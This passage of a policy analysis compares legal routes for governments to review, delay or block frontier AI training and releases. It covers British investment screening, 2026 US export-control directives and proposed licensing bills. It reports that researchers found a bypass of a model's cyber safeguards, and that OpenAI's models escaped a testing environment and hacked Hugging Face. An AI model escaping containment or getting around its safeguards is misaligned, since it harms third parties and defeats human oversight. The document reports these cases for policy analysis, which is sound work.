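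That last-resort power could be useful for AI, because a model may turn out to have dangerous capabilities that its testers missed. Under the British rule, a clearance would be final unless someone had misled the government.

### Whether an AI release would qualify

All these regimes apply to changes of ownership or control. Under the British Act, a "trigger event" occurs when somebody gains control of a company or an asset. An ordinary model release probably does not qualify, because the developer keeps control of the model.

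Sending questions to a model on the developer's servers looks more like buying a service than gaining control of an asset. The Act defines an asset broadly, covering "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. The University of Warwick's *National security* page gives researchers examples including source code, algorithms and databases, and model weights would almost certainly fit. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that allows them to use it, or to direct its use, more than they could before. The developer's customers do not receive the weights or decide how the model runs. The Act also exempts most purchases by consumers.

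A licence that hands over the weights is more likely to count, because a company given a copy to run and adapt could use an asset it could not use before. The first deal the government blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence of vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The university would have remained the owner. A licence of weights would also need a connection with the UK, as the official notes on *Part 1* of the Act explain. Neither party would have to report the licence.

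Publishing open weights is like granting a licence to everyone. On a literal reading of the law, each company that downloads the model might gain control of an asset. Even then, the minister would have to call in a particular company's download and show a risk from that company's control of its copy. An order against one company would not stop others from using their copies.

Cloud contracts are harder to classify. Computers in a British data centre are physical property, which the Act also covers. A developer that leases a whole cluster for its exclusive use might gain control of it, while one that buys computing by the hour probably receives only a service. A developer training on computers it already owns acquires nothing. Ministers might therefore be able to call in a training run on a leased cluster but have no power over an identical run on computers the developer already owns. The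 Act was not written to control training, and using it that way would produce arbitrary results.

The Act is more useful when an AI company is sold. A minister could let a foreign buyer take over a British developer on condition that the weights stayed in the UK. But the minister could impose this condition only because of the sale, and the developer could release a far more dangerous model the following year without a new trigger event.

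### Compulsory notice for some, discretion for the rest

The Act requires notice of a defined class of transactions and lets ministers call in any others at their discretion. This combination could suit AI releases, although the Act's trigger does not.

The discretionary power to call in deals makes it safer to keep the compulsory notification list short. The government can drop businesses that use off-the-shelf AI from the list because it could still call in a purchase of one. Without that power, officials would have good reason to list every conceivable risk. An AI statute could require notice only for the most capable general-purpose models and let ministers call in others, such as a small biology model that a compute threshold would miss.

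Even the compulsory class in the British regime may be too wide. In the latest year, 1,135 compulsory notifications led to 42 call-ins. Mondaq's comparison raises the question of whether the regime catches too many harmless deals. The government's own review, *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)*, found that the list of activities requiring notification largely identified high-risk activities without imposing a disproportionate burden. The figures are consistent with either view, because the prospect of a call-in may deter risky buyers. A frontier AI regime would handle far fewer cases, so unnecessary notices would matter less to officials, but a delay of six to eight weeks could be expensive for a developer. Starting the review while the developer was still running its own tests would reduce that delay.

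An AI call-in power would be harder to enforce than investment screening. The lawyers Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026) report in *It's that time of the year again* that the government identified 42 potential offences of completing a deal without approval in the latest year and imposed no penalties. It can be lenient because an unapproved purchase is void, and the risk of not legally owning the company deters buyers. Declaring a release of open weights void would have no useful effect, so an AI statute would need penalties that deter developers beforehand.

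Unreported cases would also be harder for officials to find. Takeovers leave traces in company filings and the financial press, which helps explain how the government found 27 unreported deals to call in over four years. A training run or a model used only inside a company may leave no public trace. Without powers to request information from developers and data-centre operators, ministers could call in little beyond the models that companies had already announced.

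## The case for executive discretion, and its use in the United States in 2026

In June and July 2026, the American government forced two AI models offline, slowed the release of a third, and reportedly began choosing who could use new models first. It had no statute for AI models comparable to the one British ministers use to call in takeovers, which sets the grounds, deadlines and remedies. It relied instead on a presidential order, export-control law written for other purposes, and requests that companies were reluctant to refuse.

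### The order of June 2

The year's first restriction on a frontier model came from its developer. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company judged a public release too dangerous. The model reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic let only a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it, under a programme called Project Glasswing. No law required Anthropic to restrict access, and the company chose who could test the model.

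Officials soon wanted a say in such decisions. In May several companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Trump planned to sign a broad executive order on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, according to Tom's Hardware. The version Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days.

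Executive Order 14409 told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", give officials early access to it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next. The 30 days of early access come before the release to those partners, which may come well before the public launch. The government would therefore see a model before any group like Glasswing's.

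The White House cited the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law as its legal basis, without naming a specific statute. That authority is enough to instruct agencies, but it does not oblige a company to hand over a model.

The order's clause denying any mandatory licence applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export-control law against a model without breaching the order, which it did ten days later.

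### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 was Anthropic's attempt to offer the public a model of the Mythos class. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber work. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a restricted group. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, but none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of the blocked abilities.

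The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had perhaps ninety minutes to comply and no way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the letter was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that the ban could also cover indirect use, for example if a company's sales software passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

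Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the model was. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around its safeguards, and officials feared that attackers could use the model in the same way. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only orally. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. The Atlantic Council reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

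The government did not publicly identify a specific threat, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But it said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work, a claim other researchers could check.

The government's motive was unclear because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over Pentagon contract terms. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused terms that allowed "any lawful purpose" and sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. On the night of the directive, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether it was aimed specifically at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness about national security. Kahn (2026), in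 *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. Girnus has a point, because Anthropic had said in April that a model of this class was too dangerous for general release, and an official who believed that would take any flaw in the safeguards seriously.

Commerce lifted the ban in stages. On June 26 it restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of vetted users, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in a letter to the company (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

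The conditions appeared in another letter from Lutnick, which Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW summarised. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

Lutnick justified withdrawing the controls by citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that a product ends up with the wrong recipient. The promise to coordinate on future models has little to do with who receives Fable 5, and it gives officials a way to get involved in the next release before anyone has found anything wrong with it. Because Commerce negotiated the terms privately, other developers cannot tell whether they would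 have to accept the same ones.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. It had told officials who the partners were. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The twelve-day wait was shorter than the ban on Fable 5 and did less damage, since nobody lost a service they were already using.

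OpenAI's account describes a request and mentions no legal order. The company could legally have refused. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic had become an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed exactly two weeks after the directive, which supports this argument but does not prove it. OpenAI already limited access to its cybersecurity model through its own programme, Daybreak, and may have shared some of the government's concerns.

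By mid-July, White House officials had also begun dictating which companies and other organisations got early access to new models, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also includes a denial from a White House official, who said that the White House does not provide approvals for AI releases by private companies. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company may wait for an informal go-ahead even if the White House issues no formal approval.

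The framework required by the June order could have cleared this up. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agencies had until August 1 to define a covered frontier model. Shortly before the deadline, Hess (2026) still listed the review process and the definition as unknown, and asked whether the system was truly voluntary, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. In early August an official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

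The administration did not publish the text. In mid-October Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, was still asking who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question directly affects Britain, because UK AISI can test American models before release only if their developers cooperate.

### From the accord to November

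On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The reported terms concern how companies supervise themselves and would not on their own let an official stop a release.

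Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members named in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report should be due around the start of February 2027. It will also consider how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

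Trump did not announce any power for the Force to block models, but its members could still influence such decisions through their own departments. Anthropic has reason to worry about that. Kahn reported that Michael had publicly attacked the company and its executives before the June directive.

Commerce does not appear to have made review before launch compulsory. Its mid-November interim rule instead restricts the use of advanced AI chips by Chinese and certain other foreign companies that rent computing power in third countries. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The nearest thing to a compulsory review is Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models, which covers only Anthropic.

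Developers continued to release frontier models that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped a widely cited index of model capability, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Without a published framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials had any part in that restriction.

### What existing law can reach

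| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis given | Could a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | The president's general authority | Yes |
| June 12 | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control law | No |
| June 26 | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | None, since it was a request | Yes, in law |
| August | Unpublished framework | Executive Order 14409 | Yes, in law |
| September 29 | White House accord | None, since it was a voluntary agreement | Yes |
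| November | Remote-access rule for chips | Export-control law | No |

Only export-control law let the government compel compliance. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends specified goods, software or technology abroad. Releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export", which is how an export directive came to cover Anthropic's own staff.

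Commerce usually imposes such requirements through published rules, but its export-control bureau can also write to a single company about a particular product, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about chips for China, HSF Kramer reports, and the June 12 letter worked in much the same way. Export control appeals to officials who want to act the same day because the bureau need not consult anyone or publish its reasons first.

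The law is easier to apply to a transfer of model weights than to an online service. Fable 5's customers received answers, while the weights stayed on servers the developer controlled. The bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to that guidance. It adds that the bureau had earlier backed a bill on remote access, apparently because the bureau thought it needed a new statute.

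If the old reasoning also applies to models, the June directive probably went further than the statute allows. The government could reply that the output a model gives a user, such as working attack code, is itself technology. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the directive in June, but Commerce withdrew the controls within days, so the court may have little left to decide.

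Even on a generous reading, export control does not cover most of what a call-in power would. It does not let Commerce stop an American company from releasing a model to Americans, using it internally with American staff, or training its successor at home. Fable 5 became unavailable in the United States only because Anthropic could not distinguish American users from others. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, so a second similar directive might leave the model available to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse it. The export regulations also generally exclude published software and technology, so they offer little control over open weights that anyone can already download.

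Title I of the Defense Production Act 1950, the law that also underlies American screening of foreign investment, lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Congress has to renew these powers periodically. An administration could use them to give the Pentagon priority access to a model or to a data centre's chips, and a large enough allocation would delay a commercial training run. Using them to forbid a release would be much harder to justify under the Act.

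Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry, so the Act could support a duty to notify more easily than a veto. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration did not publicly rely on the Act for any of the steps in the table.

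### The administration's case

The administration has not defended executive discretion in a single document, but its orders and its officials' remarks together contain most of a defence.

The first argument for executive discretion is speed. The June order promises technology "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats". A letter can take effect within hours, while a review with notice and a hearing would leave a dangerous model online for weeks unless the statute also contained an emergency power. The government also cleared models fairly quickly, GPT-5.6 after twelve days and Fable 5 after eighteen, while a harmless British takeover typically waits about eight weeks. Clayton linked the harm of delay to competition with other countries, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

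Officials may also know things that they cannot publish. The order classifies the benchmarking process without explaining why, but the likely reason is that a public threshold would reveal to hackers and foreign governments which abilities the NSA fears most, and perhaps which weaknesses in American systems it is trying to protect. This argument is stronger for the benchmark than for the Fable 5 directive, because the evidence for the directive reportedly came from researchers at Amazon, and Anthropic said that it had reviewed the underlying report.

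Discretion is also flexible, because officials can change a framework without waiting for Congress. The order commits the administration to working with industry as "capabilities evolve". The British takeover regime shows the danger of fixing definitions in law, since its definition of AI predates ChatGPT and ministers were still trying to replace it in 2026. Commerce was able to reopen Mythos 5 to a few users first and withdraw the rest of the controls four days later. A well-drafted statute could allow the same steps, but Congress would have to anticipate them.

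Trump's strongest objection is to a permanent regulator. His order praises his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers, and the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". A licensing agency would have to examine harmless models along with dangerous ones, and would be hard to abolish once it had staff and a budget. Under the order, existing bodies such as the NSA and the Treasury share the work. This saves less than it seems to, because the models still have to be tested and the government has few people who can do it.

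Finally, officials present compulsion as exceptional. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" and that the government had first begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. If that is accurate, the government tried persuasion first and lifted the ban once it had the cooperation it wanted. But the official spoke anonymously, and a few hours is a short time for a company to investigate a reported flaw in a product that, by its own count, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

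Critics accept part of this case. The Center for American Progress grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. They object largely to the administration's lack of rules.

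### The objection that companies cannot know the rule

Anthropic's complaint about the directive also concerns other developers. It believes that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so narrow bypasses exist for every model on the market. If one such bypass were enough for a ban, Commerce would have to ban every model. Commerce acted only against Anthropic's, so its rule must have included something else, such as a judgement about how capable Mythos 5 was or how the company had behaved. Other developers have to infer that rule from Anthropic's case, so they cannot comply with it.

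The classified threshold creates a similar problem, because officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public or consulting anyone (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The law firm also asks whether officials might use the 30 days of early access to extract concessions from developers. Anthropic's promise about its future models is a concession of roughly this kind, although Commerce obtained it through export controls.

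Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee, and a president who holds back one company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead. The center offers no evidence that either has happened, but under an unpublished framework it might take years for anyone to find out.

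The order offers a partial reply. A developer can ask officials whether its model is covered by the voluntary review, and agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so private guidance could reach everyone who has to follow the rule without informing attackers. This would be a reasonable answer if developers could also learn what would get a model banned, but nothing in the order entitles them to that information, and customers such as Legion have nobody to ask. Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable 5 before the launch, yet by Anthropic's account the letter of June 12 still came without specific details of the security concern.

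Other developers cannot learn from officials' public remarks how to avoid the next directive. The White House official who spoke to CNBC denied that the government approves releases, and the one who spoke to Politico blamed Anthropic for failing to cooperate.

Companies also have little incentive to seek a court ruling. Anthropic negotiated over the export controls instead of suing and had its models back in under three weeks. HSF Kramer suggests that other businesses may also get faster and better results by negotiating. That is probably sound advice for a single company, but each settlement leaves the limits of the power untested in court.

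Congress may get the framework before a court does. Several senators had asked the administration for information about it by late summer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. The chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

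## The case for requiring approval before every large training run or release

Requiring government approval before every large training run or release would reverse the American default. Congress may be more receptive to the idea from January, when Democrats take over both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the party to put a pause on advanced AI development at the top of its agenda "on day one", Wilkins reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026).

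### Why supporters want permission first

Supporters' first concern is irreversible harm. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent behind the most far-reaching bill, fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Fines and lawsuits deter a company from causing harm it could pay for, but they are much less effective against the risk of a disaster whose damages would be many times what the company is worth.

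The developer also has a stake in going ahead. In an invented example, a release would earn a company $10 billion but carries a 0.5% chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion, so the expected damage is $25 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion and the release looks profitable. This calculation leaves out the benefits to customers that the company does not capture as earnings, so it does not prove that developers always take too much risk. But if the worst case is bad enough, even a careful company can favor a release that the public would reject.

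Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who wrote the bill with Sanders, told reporters that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk is "not how this works in any other industry". In a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors accuse companies of claiming to want a slowdown while racing ahead. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who backs the bill and a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the current path will most likely end in "existential catastrophe". These few endorsements don't show how common such views are inside the companies.

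A power used only in exceptional cases also depends on somebody noticing the danger in time. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Scripps News article *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI learned of the attack after Hugging Face did, a minister waiting for warning signs would probably have learned of it even later. However, the models escaped during testing, so a rule that covered only releases would not have applied. The incident therefore supports an approval requirement only if that requirement also covers development.

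Requiring approval helps when nobody would otherwise have examined the model. It also helps when the evidence is unclear, because the developer must produce better evidence before going ahead, whereas under a reserve power the government must produce it before stepping in. It does not help when reviewers examine a model and miss a dangerous ability, because they will approve it.

### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

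American drug law once worked much like a reserve power. Under a 1938 statute, a company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and could sell its drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company dropped its application. In 1962 Congress barred the sale of any new drug until the FDA had approved it.

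The old law kept thalidomide off the American market, so the episode does not show that reserve powers fail. Supporters of licensing would say the law worked because one reviewer was stubborn. But Richardson-Merrell had meanwhile given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials, which needed no approval, and some of their patients had babies with birth defects. Companies must now notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people, then wait 30 days in case it objects. AI developers likewise give models to selected partners before the public launch, and a rule that applied only from launch would miss the same kind of exposure.

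Nuclear regulation is the closest precedent for approving both training and release. Under the traditional American procedure, a utility needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. But regulators can approve something unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software involved. The regulator had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and an AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to do the same.

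Nuclear operators in many countries have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it gives a novice no significant help in making a nerve agent. The developer breaks this into smaller, checkable claims: that testers tried to get such help with the safeguards switched off and after further training, that chemists judged the answers, that the tests resembled the real task closely enough for the results to apply to it, and that thieves could not easily take the weights and retrain the model. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest of these claims, which is harder to do when the developer submits only test scores.

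Before a training run, the developer has no finished model to test. It would have to argue for approval from smaller models, its forecast of what the new model will be able to do, its security, and the points during training at which it would stop and check. This argument would be much weaker than one based on tests of a finished model, at least until forecasts of dangerous abilities improve.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because of its long record, and missed the fire risk. AI developers would write their safety cases under far more commercial pressure.

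A more serious problem with the reactor comparison is that AI developers have no accepted theory that predicts a model's behaviour from its training, whereas nuclear engineers can calculate how often a pump fails and what happens when it does. Supporters of licensing reply that this is a good reason to make developers prove their case first. That is reasonable, but if reviewers demanded proof to the nuclear standard, probably no frontier model would pass, and the licensing requirement would in effect be a ban.

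### A staged route to preapproval

A government could introduce licensing in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a path that starts with a duty to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more capable, developers would also have to submit a risk assessment or safety case before training, with evidence about expected capabilities, security and plans for testing. In time, regulators might have to approve each run in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A run would not go ahead if the developer could not satisfy regulators that the risk was low enough.

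Release would follow a similar course. Developers would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would test the models, and eventually regulators would decide whether to authorise deployment. Regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of refusing.

To enforce this, Belfield would let only participants have access to large numbers of advanced chips. Auditors could check data centres for unreported runs, perhaps by sending electronic challenges to randomly chosen chips and seeing whether they responded in time. This would give officials a way to find training that leaves no public trace, which they don't have under investment screening.

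The stages let a regulator learn before it has to refuse anyone approval. The plan depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous, visible concentrations of computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make the plan much less attractive.

### What the American bills would require

Few of the bills usually described as licensing bills would require a licence. In December 2024, the Republican senator Mitt Romney and four Republican, Democratic and independent colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. It would create a review office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The office would design a test of whether a model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, compared with what a person could do without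 it. Developers would run the test themselves and submit the results with written notice that they intended to deploy the model.

The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. If it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, it could prohibit deployment, but would have to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review and appeal to the commerce secretary, with 90 days allowed for each, so a contested case might take nine months. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

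This is closer to a call-in power than to prior approval, because the office picks its cases. The bill also does not expressly require a developer to wait while the office decides, although it bans the deployment of a model that the office has prohibited. The commerce secretary could make rules on timing, which might close this gap.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. CongressDocket gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations, which the energy secretary could change by rule if Congress approved.

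Under the bill, the department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but a developer that had cooperated fully could release the model even if the report was alarming. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests and does not define how much a developer must do to count as taking part, so a slow department might hold up a harmless model. Its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later decisions. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

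The Sanders–Casar bill, introduced that month, goes much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and further approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Scripps News reports that developers would also need a federal charter and have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

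Development of advanced models would stop until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that this pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the two earlier bills. The length of the pause would depend on whoever has to set up the department. An administration hostile to the law could prolong the pause by failing to hire people, or could leave it unenforced.

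The sponsors also changed their definition of superintelligence during drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page outline by Sanders and Casar from early September, included systems that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Their September 23 press release described systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Under the earlier wording, a developer could reasonably have wondered whether the ban covered its current model.

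The bill was still in committee in November, and Wilkins doubts that more moderate Democrats will support it. Even if they did, President Trump could veto it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a more modest bill in July that would let officials see models early. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), its main requirement is that developers give the NSA their model weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for those that fail to comply. A company earning billions might lose less money by paying the fine than by delaying a release for three weeks. The bill would give officials time to examine a model, but they would need a separate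 power to refuse its release.

On September 29, Warner sought unanimous consent for a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. A single senator's objection blocks such a request, and Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senators never voted on the bill, so the failed request is little evidence of how many support it.

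### China's filing system

China already reviews some AI services before they reach the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to people in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is legally a filing, but in practice the provider cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing.

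The provider applies to the regulator's provincial office, which checks the documents and tests the service. The office then passes the case to the national regulator for a final decision. An app that only connects to a model already on the national list registers with the provincial office instead of going through a second full review. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered another 105 apps.

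A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that the assessment covers, including subversion, discrimination, and breaches of privacy and trade secrets. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Assessors also sample the training data for illegal content.

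China's system is therefore good evidence that a government can review hundreds of services a year without stopping its companies from building strong models. Most of its tests concern what a model may say, so it is poor evidence that a government can recognise a model capable of a major cyberattack. The system also does not license training, because the measures exclude research and development that a company has not offered to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model and use it internally without filing.

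Compared with the proposals, China's system controls release but not training. The two earlier American bills let developers train models freely and release them unless officials intervene.

| Scheme | Permission to train? | Permission to release? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Romney bill | No | No, but officials may review and prohibit |
| 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | No, but the developer must take part in testing |
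| 2026 Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, for advanced models | Yes |
| Belfield's final stage | Yes, for frontier runs | Yes, for potentially high-risk models |
| China's filing system | No | Yes, for many public services |

### Harmless models and smaller companies

Licensing delays every model above the threshold, including harmless ones. It can also be expensive. NuScale, an American nuclear company, says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application for its small reactor design, and the regulator's technical review took about three and a half years. Fewer new drugs reached American patients after a 1962 drug law, although economists still argue over how much of the fall the law caused.

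Belfield replies that a compute threshold exempts most of the industry. Only a few companies could do frontier runs, each once or twice a year, and they already assessed the risks during months of planning. Sharing those assessments with a regulator would add little to the cost. This argument is more convincing for training than for release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, and a regulator that examined every version from scratch would always have another version waiting for review.

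The FDA requires a drug maker to get approval before making a major change to an approved medicine, but lets it report minor changes in its annual report. An AI regulator could similarly require a full review for a new model and only a notice for a small update. It would need a good way to tell the two apart, because even light fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Reviews could also overlap with the developer's own tests. Even a 90-day review of every model need not reduce the number released each year, though customers would get each model about three months later.

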